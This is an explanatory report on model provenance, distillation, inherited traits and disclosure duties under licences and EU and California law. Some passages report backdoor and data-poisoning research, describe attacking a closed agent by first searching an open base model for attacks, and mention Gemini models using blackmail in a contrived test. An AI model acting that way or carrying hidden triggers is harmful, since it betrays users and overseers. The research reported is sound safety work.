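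The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false match at or below 1% across 100 candidates, the tester must require a p-value of 0.0001 or less for each. This works even if the comparisons are not independent. The training-order test can often meet this standard, since many of its p-values are far smaller. With 999 decoys, the watermark test's lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so it would need at least 9,999 decoys to meet the standard. Stemma's benchmark has too few unrelated pairs to show what threshold would give an error rate of one in 10,000.

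In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), Qiu, Zeng and colleagues instead test the whole list of candidates together. For each prompt, they measure how far the suspect's answer is from each candidate's. They then shuffle these distances among the candidates many times to estimate how close the closest candidate would be by chance. If the closest candidate is significantly closer than that, they move it to a set of probable ancestors and repeat the test on the rest until the result is no longer significant.

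In trials with 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the resulting set included both ancestors 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. The trials used models of up to 3 billion parameters and 100,000 prompts each. The method's formal guarantee covers the risk of missing true ancestors but does not limit how many unrelated models enter the set. Its null hypothesis is that all the remaining candidates are equally close to the suspect, which is often false even when they are unrelated to it. If the list included an unrelated model trained on nearly the same text as the suspect, such as the deduplicated Pythia, that model would stand out and could well be misidentified as an ancestor.

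No correction for multiple comparisons works if the tester leaves some of them out. Someone who tries several tests, reference models and sets of prompts, then publishes only the most striking match, has made many comparisons that readers can't see. A reported match is therefore much more convincing if the report names the candidates, test and threshold that the tester chose beforehand.

### What a closed product exposes

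Most commercial APIs return little more than text, so outsiders can test most closed products only by comparing answers, and these tests have no guaranteed error rate. Tests with stronger guarantees need either something that only the upstream developer has or access that the product's maker would have to grant. When the suspect is itself an open-weight model, as in the accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek, anyone can obtain its weights and token probabilities, but outsiders still lack the teacher's hidden reasoning and watermark key.

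Researchers have also validated these tests mostly on models far smaller than the products in dispute. Composer 2 would be a useful test case because its base model is known, but none of these studies included it.

| Method | Relation tested | Needed from the suspect | Needed from the source's side | Possible through a typical closed API? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token comparison (Nikolić and colleagues) | Derived weights | The next token after many short prompts | Query access to the source, plus reference models | Yes, but chat formatting weakens it |
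| Stemma (Zhang and colleagues) | Derived weights | 160 multiple-choice answers | Token probabilities | Yes, if the source is open-weight |
| Candidate set (Qiu and colleagues) | Derived weights, many candidates | Answers to up to 100,000 prompts | Query access to every candidate | In principle, at considerable cost |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Derived weights | Probabilities of supplied text, or millions of short continuations | The ordered training record | Only with the upstream developer's help, and at considerable effort |
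| Weight comparison (Zhu and colleagues) | Shared starting weights | The weights | The weights | No |
| Reference-based detection (Rawat and colleagues) | Distillation | Probabilities of supplied text, and a suitable earlier model | The teacher's answers with full reasoning | Usually not |
| Watermark detection (Chang and colleagues) | Distillation | About 1,900 answers on the right subject | Watermarked answers and the secret key | Yes, but only for the key's owner or an auditor it authorises |

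## What a closed product inherits from its source

Descent concerns how a model came to exist, while dependence concerns what would change if its source changed. Composer 2 will always descend from Kimi K2.5, but Cursor could depend on Kimi a great deal or hardly at all. There are three kinds of dependence:

- *Inherited behaviour.* The product has abilities, biases or weaknesses that came from the source model.
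- *Continued supply.* The product's maker still needs something from the upstream developer, such as a newer base.
- *Shared failure.* Many products have the same source, so one flaw can affect all of them at once.

One way to test a product's dependence on an upstream model is to ask how the product would be affected if someone found a flaw in the model, if its developer withdrew it, or if it had never existed. One of these scenarios may barely affect a product while another affects it badly.

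### Traits carried by unrelated text

Suppose the flaw is in a teacher model, and the developer of the student has removed every training example that displays it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this may not be enough. They called the effect *subliminal learning*, and their paper has since appeared in Nature, as Scientific American notes. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

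1. Tell a model in its system prompt that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
4. Ask the copy for its favourite animal.

The student model sometimes names cats far more often after training, even though its training examples never contained the word. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that this effect does not appear when the teacher and student come from different starting models.

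There is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose a developer gives the teacher its trait by making a small change d to its weights, and let J describe how the model's outputs on some text respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jd. If a copy of the original trains to match the teacher's outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd, and

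d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights would have a different J and would have no particular tendency to move towards the teacher's trait. The argument holds only for small steps.

In practice the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA at various ranks to train a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and afterwards in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. When they tested the rank-32 model without the system prompt used in training, the figure fell to 12.9%, close to its level before training.

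Later work suggests that the effect is still hard to remove by cleaning the data. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) forced two teachers with different favourite animals to write the same numbers, so that only the commas, spacing, length and stopping point could vary. The teachers' answers were then identical in 92–93% of cases. Their students still differed, but the effect was reversed, and the student of the teacher that favoured ravens now favoured them less than the other student did.

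Subliminal traits can also last through many rounds of distillation. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed one trait through ten generations of models, using a *probe* that detects the trait in a model's internal activity. The signal dropped sharply at the first step and then declined slowly. In the tenth generation, it was still 57.5% as strong as in the teacher. Some models no longer showed the trait in their behaviour, although the probe still detected it.

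Subliminal learning requires both models to start from the same weights, which limits its relevance to commercial products. A company could meet this requirement by downloading an open base model and fine-tuning it on answers from the assistant that the base's developer built on it. Moonshot has never had Claude's weights, so subliminal learning is a poor explanation for anything Kimi may have picked up from Claude.

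### Traits that pass between different models

Models with different starting weights can still inherit traits in more ordinary ways. In June 2026, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind published experiments on three unwelcome traits of Google's Gemini models. Gemini sometimes denied that the year was 2026, sometimes used blackmail in a highly contrived test, and expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong.

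The team fine-tuned the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo project, keeping the prompts the same but changing the teacher model that answered them. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student model kept the blackmail and the confusion about dates. Both traits largely disappeared with answers from Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 or the models that Olmo's developers had used. The distress depended more on the choice of prompts than on the teacher.

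The researchers then tried to find the examples responsible. About 7% of the prompts led to an answer that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's eliminated the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts changed almost nothing. The same was true of blackmail when they replaced or deleted role-play prompts, which made up about 5% of the total. Apparently the rest of Gemini's answers were enough to convey the trait, and the student avoided it only if it saw another model behave differently in the relevant situations.

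A developer who discovers a flaw in a teacher may have to replace the teacher's answers, because deleting the bad ones may not work. Flash and Pro have different starting weights, which makes subliminal learning a less likely explanation. But both are Google models, and the team calls its results preliminary.

Two studies from October 2026 found that attitudes to safety can also pass from teacher to student. *Imprinting* distilled ordinary task skills from teachers modified to be more or less willing to accept harm. Compared with students of the unmodified Qwen teacher, all three student models became less careful when taught by a harm-accepting version and more careful when taught by a harm-avoiding one. *Can Native Safety Travel?* transferred resistance to harmful requests from a small model, SafeLM, to two Llama models with different tokenizers. The benefit persisted but was weaker than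 within one model family.

Most of these experiments used thousands of examples, whereas Anthropic accuses Moonshot of collecting millions. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that a teacher's hidden trait can become easier to detect in the student as data grows, so small experiments may understate what a large campaign transfers.

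### Political censorship

Censorship is the inherited trait that most worries American officials, and testers have measured it in several Chinese models. A derived model starts with whatever restrictions are in its base model's weights.

CTGT, the firm that matched Ox Alpha's tokenizer to GLM, also audited Ox Alpha for political censorship by comparing its answers to sensitive prompts with its answers to similar neutral ones. CTGT could not statistically distinguish Ox Alpha from DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most censored model it had tested, on Xi Jinping personally or on the legitimacy of Chinese rule at home, but Ox Alpha answered like an American model on Xinjiang and Taiwan. Ox Alpha seemed about six times less censored than DeepSeek's model on average, but The Next Web explains that this average is misleading because seven topics produced almost the whole score and the other 68 pairs of prompts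 contributed practically nothing.

Western auditors nearly always ask about Xinjiang and Taiwan, so a company that checked Z.ai's model this way before building on it would probably find no censorship. A tester who instead tried five of CTGT's pairs at random would miss every censored topic more than half the time. Even a prompt about a censored topic can fail to reveal the censorship. Ox Alpha refused a prompt about the dissident Liu Xiaobo once and then answered it in full with identical settings.

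Censorship also depends on the language of the prompt. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier relative of the models behind Composer and Tenet. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A company that sells an English-language product might therefore not notice the problem until it had Chinese-speaking customers.

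Avoiding Chinese bases would not remove the problem entirely. Fortune (2026) describes an audit of American models that compared their answers in different languages. Raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found in *An Export We Don’t Want* that the models it tested were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments as permissive ones. The Board does not know why, but one plausible cause is web text written under censorship, which can end up in any developer's training data even if they don't use a Chinese model.

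Developers can also reduce a model's censorship. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups did this with DeepSeek-R1 by fine-tuning it on factual answers, or by finding and editing the weights most associated with censorship. The altered models largely kept their abilities. But these groups set out to remove censorship, and a company that trains its base model on programming tasks has no particular reason to.

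Distillation seems to transfer this trait less readily. CTGT trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to financial tasks, then asked the student and DeepSeek's model about politics. Semafor reports that DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student said evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". cgorlla's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* reports that the student's political answers stayed the same as the original GPT-OSS's. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, a Qwen model trained on Claude's everyday answers kept its own positions on China.

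CTGT's result is encouraging for companies that want to teach their models narrow skills using a Chinese teacher model, but it covers only one pair of models and one subject. Questions about discounted cash flow are unlikely to bring out a teacher's political bias, and a student trained on history or news might inherit much more of it. The result is also weak evidence about Composer 2, which Cursor built from Kimi's weights, not just its answers.

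### Refusals and security weaknesses

A company that builds on open weights inherits only part of the original developer's safety measures. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI combine a model trained to refuse harmful requests with separate programs that monitor prompts and answers. Those programs run on the companies' servers and are not part of a model's weights, so a company that builds on open weights has to supply its own.

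A product built on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, might inherit both its weaknesses and its resistance to hijacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. However, none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack it when it worked as an agent, and it withstood new attacks better than the other open-weight models tested.

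The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from developing attacks. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Tenet still contains all of K3's original weights, so it may also fail to refuse requests for help with attacks. However, customers can reach Tenet only through Harvey's software, which may block such requests.

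A derived model can also have weaknesses that its base lacked. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models built on the same architecture and found that distillation from DeepSeek-R1 cut the score for resisting adversarial attacks from 56.9 to 2.6. The comparison does not show that the weakness came from R1 itself, because the training method may have damaged protections the student already had, and a different teacher might have caused similar damage.

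To find out how much of a trait a product keeps, a tester could put the same questions to the product, its base and an unrelated model, and calculate

r = (s(product) − s(unrelated)) / (s(base) − s(unrelated))

where s is the score for the trait. If the base endorsed 26% of a set of talking points, an unrelated model 6% and the product 16%, the product would have kept half of the difference. Composer 2 and Tenet would be good subjects because their bases are known and downloadable, but there seems to be no public test of this kind for either.

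### Flaws that pass inspection

Testers know to look for the flaws described so far. A *backdoor* is harder to find because it makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers trained backdoors into models and later safety training did not remove them. A downstream developer's own training might therefore fail to remove one too.

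Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that screening training data is not a complete defence. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues had Claude write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data. Both studies used small models, and they show that such flaws are possible, not that Kimi, Qwen, GLM or any other named model is compromised. Semafor notes that nobody has produced solid evidence that Chinese models contain hidden security backdoors. The same uncertainty applies to American open-weight models, since their developers could also have trained on poisoned data without knowing it.

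Having the weights helps to a limited extent. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to search a fine-tuned model for inherited traits by finding the direction in which training most consistently pushed it. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person has to push the model along that direction and judge whether its behaviour changes or only its competence. The method is a screening tool, and a clean result does not prove that a model is safe.

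### One flaw in many products

If ten products have different flaws, customers can switch between them and regulators can deal with the failures one at a time. A common base removes some of this protection. Suppose each of ten products has a base with a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and each product has an 80% chance of keeping its base's flaw through later training. On average 0.4 products will be affected, whether the bases are separate or shared. The chance of a large simultaneous failure is very different:

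| | Ten separate bases | One shared base |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of affected products | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least five are affected | about 1 in 46,000 | about 1 in 20 |

The figures in the table are invented, and they overstate the advantage of having several bases. Separate bases are not really independent, because unrelated models learn from much of the same web text and make many of the same mistakes.

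Attackers can also exploit a shared base. Someone who wants to hijack a closed coding agent can normally only send it prompts and see what happens, and its maker may notice. If the attacker knows that the agent derives from Kimi K2.5, they can download Kimi, use their own computers to search for an attack that works on it, and then try that attack on the product. The product's later training might defeat the attack. Keeping the base secret gives only limited protection, because an identifier in the product's traffic or a provenance test can reveal it.

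One advantage of a shared base is that when a researcher finds a flaw in it, the makers of every product built on it can respond. But the makers have to know which base they are using, and customers can check whether a warning applies to them only if the maker has told them. Airbnb's guests, unlike its employees, would not know to read a warning about Qwen.

It is hard to say how concentrated the market is. Cursor and Harvey both chose Kimi models, though different versions. The effect of a shared failure would depend on how many people use the products and for what, and no public figures show this.

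### When a supplier stops

If Moonshot shut down tomorrow, Cursor and Harvey could keep running Composer 2.5 and Tenet, and would have a problem only when they wanted a better base model.

That may happen fairly soon, because base models age. Kimi K2.5 was eight weeks old when Cursor launched Composer 2 on it in March 2026, according to the investor Tunguz. Composer 2.5 uses the same base, which is now more than ten months old. At the time of the Composer 2 launch, Tunguz put the average age of leading open models at seven weeks for Chinese models and eight months for American ones, so an American company that wanted a recent base had few domestic options. It has had more since October, when Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

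Upstream developers can stop publishing their best work or release successors under stricter terms. Alibaba, for example, has published many Qwen models but has sold others, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. Meinhardt and colleagues write that the Chinese government has played a substantial part in the growth of open-weight models, and that nothing guarantees its support will continue. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has moved the other way and begun to release the weights of some of its flagships.

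In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Companies that have already built on Kimi or Qwen would therefore lose nothing, but the rules could still slow or prevent future releases, depending on how officials apply the simplified licensing. The Trump administration is also debating how to handle Chinese open models, according to Semafor, and a company in the United States could lose the right to use a model even though it still has the weights.

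Access to a closed model can end much more abruptly. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the US government withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 because of security concerns. The interruption was temporary, as Anthropic has since released newer versions of both. But a company whose product ran on one of those models had no copy to fall back on, whereas a company with downloaded weights would have had months to find a replacement. By this measure, building on an open model made Cursor and Harvey less dependent than they had been as resellers.

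A developer that changes its base model cannot simply move its later training onto the new weights, because it adjusted that training to the old ones. With a different base, Harvey would have to repeat much of Tenet's two-month training run. It could reuse its legal assignments and marking schemes, which may well be the more valuable part of the work.

Cursor depended only slightly on Kimi K2.5 in particular. Without it, Cursor could probably have made a somewhat different Composer 2 from DeepSeek V3.2 or GLM-5. Cursor depended more on open-weight models in general, because without any of them it would have had to train a base model itself.

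### Two steps from the teacher

Composer 2 is the natural example of the full three-step chain, if the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude is true. The three thought experiments have quite different results for Cursor's direct source and for the alleged teacher behind it:

| Event | If it concerns Kimi K2.5 | If it concerns Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a serious flaw | Composer 2 probably has it too, unless Cursor's training removed it | Composer 2 has it only if Moonshot's collected answers conveyed it and it survived two developers' training |
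| The developer withdraws the model | Composer 2 keeps running, but Cursor needs a different base next time | Composer 2 is unaffected, and Moonshot loses a possible teacher for later models |
| The model never existed | Cursor starts from another open model | Kimi K2.5 is probably weaker, by an unknown amount |

The slow decay over ten generations reported in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* is a poor guide to this chain, because the models in that experiment shared their starting weights, while Claude and Kimi do not. Only what showed in Claude's answers could reach Kimi and, through Kimi, Composer 2.

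A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its working habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model trained on records of Claude's work. SWE-agent-LM-32B used Claude's full range of actions but varied them less. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of Claude's patterns of tool use and its failed attempts shared 19.3%, so copying Claude more closely made little difference to whether it succeeded.

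A student model may also inherit gaps. Kimi K3 scored well on general tests but much worse than the leading American models at developing software attacks. The Decoder suggests this may be because Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about hacking, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples. That is plausible, but one would then expect a similar gap in GLM-5.2, because Anthropic also accuses its developer, Z.ai, of distilling Claude. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as equal to that of an American model from February 2026, and its overall ability as equal to that of one from December 2025. Moonshot may simply have given other skills priority in Kimi K3.

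Composer 2 may therefore have benefited from Claude without depending on it in any practical way today. Claude's answers may have made Kimi a better base for Cursor to build on, but Cursor needs nothing further from Anthropic to run Composer 2. Any flaw of Claude's would also have had to pass through two developers' training to reach it.

### The comparison with software libraries

Many in the industry consider this normal. Cursor's editor is built on Microsoft's open-source program VS Code, as Tunguz points out, and nobody considers that a scandal. Most commercial software contains hundreds of open-source libraries whose authors the customer has never heard of. Distillation is also routine. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widely used in the later training of the year's leading models. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and formerly Apple's chief privacy officer,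 told Semafor that open Chinese models are "raw materials". On this view, a company should answer for its finished product, and its choice of materials is its own business.

The comparison is fair for reuse but works less well for finding and repairing faults. A software company can list the libraries in its product, with version numbers, and check the list against public reports of security flaws. If a library is faulty, the company can read its code, replace it with a corrected version and leave the rest of the program mostly unchanged.

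Once a developer has trained all of a model's weights further, the model has no separate parts that can be replaced the way software components can. Cursor can name Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2, but it cannot identify the weights that contain Kimi's knowledge and replace them with better ones. Tenet is closer to the software case because Harvey's addition is separate from the original weights. But Harvey trained the addition to work with one version of Kimi K3, and it might work badly with a corrected version. Teacher models are even harder to list. A developer may not know which models' answers were in the web pages and public datasets it used, and it cannot remove one teacher's influence from a finished model without further training, which may not fully succeed.

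Software companies learned to list their components only gradually, after flaws in obscure libraries had affected thousands of products whose makers did not know they contained those libraries. A model's base is much easier to list than a program's libraries, since there is usually only one and the developer almost always knows what it is. The only drawbacks to naming it are some embarrassment and perhaps the loss of a commercial advantage.

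## Licences, terms of use and disclosure rules

A company may have no duty to name the source of its model, even though doing so takes only one line. Such a duty can come from the licence on the weights, a contract, or the law where the company sells its product, but most of these rules protect someone other than the customer.

### Naming the source under a licence

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence with one added condition. Any commercial product or service that uses the model or a derivative of it, and has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its interface. In the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a Cursor user quoted the condition in full and asked why Cursor had not followed it. Moonshot introduced the condition with Kimi K2 in July 2025, according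 to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggests that Moonshot added it out of concern that American companies might use Chinese models in their products without saying so.

Cursor seems to have been far above the revenue threshold when it launched Composer 2. The newsletter Natural 20 put its reported revenue at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold. The condition covers the whole product's revenue, including what Cursor earned from reselling other companies' models. The name also has to appear in the interface, so naming Kimi in a technical report would not be enough. On the wording alone, Cursor owed Moonshot a notice that it did not give at launch. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* concludes more cautiously that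 Cursor may not have been meeting the attribution terms at first.

A copyright owner can offer the same work to different people on different terms. If the commercial partnership under which Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI waived the display condition, Cursor did not breach the licence. The partnership's terms are not public. Only Moonshot could object, and it congratulated Cursor instead. Cursor's customers were not party to the licence, so it gave them no right to be told that Cursor used Kimi.

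Moonshot has since written a waiver of this kind into its standard terms. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps both thresholds for displaying the name but exempts purely internal use and any use through Moonshot's own products or "certified inference partners". A large company can therefore avoid naming Kimi K3 by renting it from a certified partner instead of running its own copy. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that trains its own derived model on a partner's platform. Harvey did this with Fireworks AI and named Kimi K3 anyway.

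The K3 licence also has a new condition for companies that sell direct access to the model. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. That is a twelfth of the revenue that triggers the display condition. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it, and predicts that Moonshot will get a share of the revenue from these deals. The condition does not apply to finished products that use the model in particular features, so it affects hosts such as Fireworks AI much more than companies such as Harvey.

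Many other open-weight models have licences that let a company sell access to them without disclosing their use. The standard MIT text, which Moonshot reproduces in its *Modified MIT License*, requires a copyright notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software", but a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives a copy. The Apache 2.0 licence adds a duty to state changes, and Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* argues that a company violates it by shipping a fine-tuned model as if it had built it from scratch. That is right for a company that distributes the weights, but a company that keeps them on its own servers ships nothing. Such a company could fine-tune Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has an Apache licence, and sell access to the result without mentioning Meta.

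Meta's older Llama models have stricter terms. A commenter in a forum discussion started by satvikpendem saw Kimi's condition as combining two of those terms, a duty to display "Built with Llama" and a special rule for companies with over 700 million monthly users. Llama's display rule also applies to small companies.

| Licence | What the maker of a hosted product must display | When |
|---|---|---|
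| MIT | Nothing | – |
| Apache 2.0 | Nothing | – |
| Llama | "Built with Llama" | At any size |
| Kimi K2.5 | "Kimi K2.5", in the interface | Above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 | "Kimi K3", in the interface | Above the same thresholds, except for internal use or use through Moonshot or a certified partner |

Kimi's condition covers the model and its "derivative works". Composer 2 is a derivative in the ordinary sense, because Cursor started from Kimi's weights. It is doubtful whether a model trained only on Kimi's answers, such as Inkling, would count as one. Nobody seems to have asked a court to decide this.

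### Contracts against training on a model's answers

Developers of closed models rely on contracts instead. For example, Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict using their models' answers to train competing systems. A contract normally binds only those who agree to it. In the three-company chain described at the start, A has a claim against B if B broke A's terms by training on the answers of A's model. Company C downloaded B's weights but has no contract with A, so A cannot sue C for breach of contract.

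C may also be a customer of A, as Cursor was of Anthropic. Even then, C's promise not to train on the answers it receives would not cover answers that B collected. A could add a term forbidding its customers to build on any model that someone else had trained on A's answers, but most customers could not know which models those were.

A might try a claim that does not depend on a contract. Under American trade secret law, a company can be liable for using a secret when it knows, or has reason to know, that someone else obtained it improperly. The American security agencies publicly named Kimi K2 and K3 in their September advisory, so a company that starts building on them now would struggle to claim it was unaware of the accusation. But Anthropic would first have to show that the answers it sells to paying customers are secrets, and that they remained secret after Moonshot published weights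 trained on them. A copyright claim looks no easier, because a student model does not normally contain copies of its teacher's answers, and American courts have held that copyright requires a human author. These arguments are largely untested against a company in C's position.

C cannot count on B's help if such a claim succeeds. Moonshot supplies K3 "as is" and expressly disclaims any warranty that the model does not infringe others' rights. Moonshot's modified MIT licence contains the same disclaimer.

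A developer may also have trouble detecting breaches of its terms. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon receives the request and promises not to share customers' prompts and answers with the companies that made the models. CNAS points out that this promise may prevent the developer from seeing signs of distillation, and that contracts between cloud companies and developers can leave it unclear who is responsible for stopping distillation.

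### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. The Act applies to companies outside Europe if they sell there. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third as much compute as the original model.

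If B is the base's compute and C is the modifier's, the test is

C / B > 1/3

Cursor published the base's share of the total, s, and the ratio follows from it:

C / B = (1 − s) / s

| | Base's share of the total | Added compute, relative to the base | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model exactly at the threshold | 75% | 0.33 | 1 |
| Composer 2 | 25% | 3 | 9 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 5.7 | 17 |

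Cursor is clearly the provider of both models under this test. For all but the most advanced models, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights, so some of the compute Cursor used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning might not count. But the Commission would have to exclude eight ninths of Cursor's compute to bring Composer 2 down to the threshold. Cursor could also argue that a coding model is not general-purpose, in which case these duties would not apply.

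Composer 2 might even fall into the Act's strictest category, models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations in total, and the Commission includes the compute behind any weights that the developer started from. Composer 2's total is four times its base's, so it would pass the limit if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. The Commission estimates training compute as

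C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. It gives the formula for models that use all their parameters at every step. Applied to the 32 billion parameters that Kimi uses for each token, it puts the limit at about 13 trillion tokens. That is not an unusual amount, since one of the Commission's own examples is a much smaller model trained on 36 trillion. Composer 2 could therefore be in the strictest category even if Kimi K2.5 was not, and Cursor would then have to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks.

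When a developer distils a model, the Commission does not require it to count the compute used to train the teacher, but it must count the compute used to generate private training data with that teacher. A student can therefore learn from a model that took a great deal of compute to train and stay well below the limit.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the base model's training compute, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ calculations if the base has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. If each of the 150 processors used for Harvey's Tenet performed 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second for 60 days, the total would be about 7.8 × 10²³, which is less than a quarter of the higher threshold but 23 times the lower one. Tenet's base, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and probably counts as having systemic risk, so on this estimate Harvey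 would stay below the threshold.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. It also has to publish a summary of its training content, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the name of the model it modified "should be clearly disclosed" there. If Cursor was the provider, it should have published a summary naming Kimi K2.5 by the time it put Composer 2 on the European market. The Commission could not yet fine it for failing to do so, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August 2026.

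The rule can exempt the models that differ least from their bases. It would require Cursor to name the base of Composer 2 but probably wouldn't require Harvey to name the base of Tenet, although Tenet is much closer to its base. A company that only renamed an open model would be even further below the threshold, because it would have used no compute of its own. The Commission designed the test to decide who must document a modified model, and it is a poor test of whether customers need to know the model's source.

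Lawyers disagree about whether a company's use of its own name closes this gap. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines as leaving responsibility for small modifications with the original provider, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. On that reading, Harvey is a provider after all. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* concludes that a company that modestly fine-tunes a model and sells the resulting product under its own brand takes on no additional duties as a model provider. Closed products nearly always carry their sellers' names, so the disagreement affects most of them. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's courts can settle the disagreement.

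### What a European training summary reveals

The summary follows a form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form treats a model's possible sources quite differently:

| How another model contributed | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| It was the base | Its name, if it was already on the European market |
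| It wrote training answers for the developer | Its name, if it is on the market, or otherwise some information about it |
| It graded attempts during training | The same |
| It cleaned or labelled existing data | Nothing about the model |
| Its answers were in a public dataset | The dataset's name, if the dataset is large |
| Its answers were in a private dataset that the developer bought | A general description, unless the dataset is publicly known |
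| Its answers were on web pages | A list of the most heavily used websites |

The developer of an Inkling-like model sold in Europe would have to name Kimi K2.5. The rules leave a larger gap for public datasets. If someone publishes a million of Claude's answers and a developer trains on them, the developer reports the dataset but doesn't have to name Claude. The same is true of bought transcripts, which Anthropic accuses SenseTime of using. Zhipu's alleged use of Claude to clean text would not need to be disclosed at all.

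For the chain from Claude to Composer 2, Cursor's summary would name Kimi K2.5 and link to Moonshot's summary, if one exists. Moonshot's would have to name Claude if Moonshot had used it to write training answers. Cursor would not need to investigate or repeat this, because its summary covers only its own training. A reader could in principle follow the links between the summaries. But a developer that named Claude would be admitting that it had broken Anthropic's terms, so the summaries are least reliable in the most disputed cases.

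The Commission can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026.

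The published summaries are poor, judging by *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list from the Dublin research group AIAL that gives each summary two grades. DeepSeek-V4's summary received two D+ grades, and the one for Microsoft's Phi-4 received a D and an F. AIAL was still evaluating 16 others, including the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### California's training-data law

The California law AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data, including the sources and owners of the datasets (Johnston, *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*). Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data, but they do not have to name the model that produced it.

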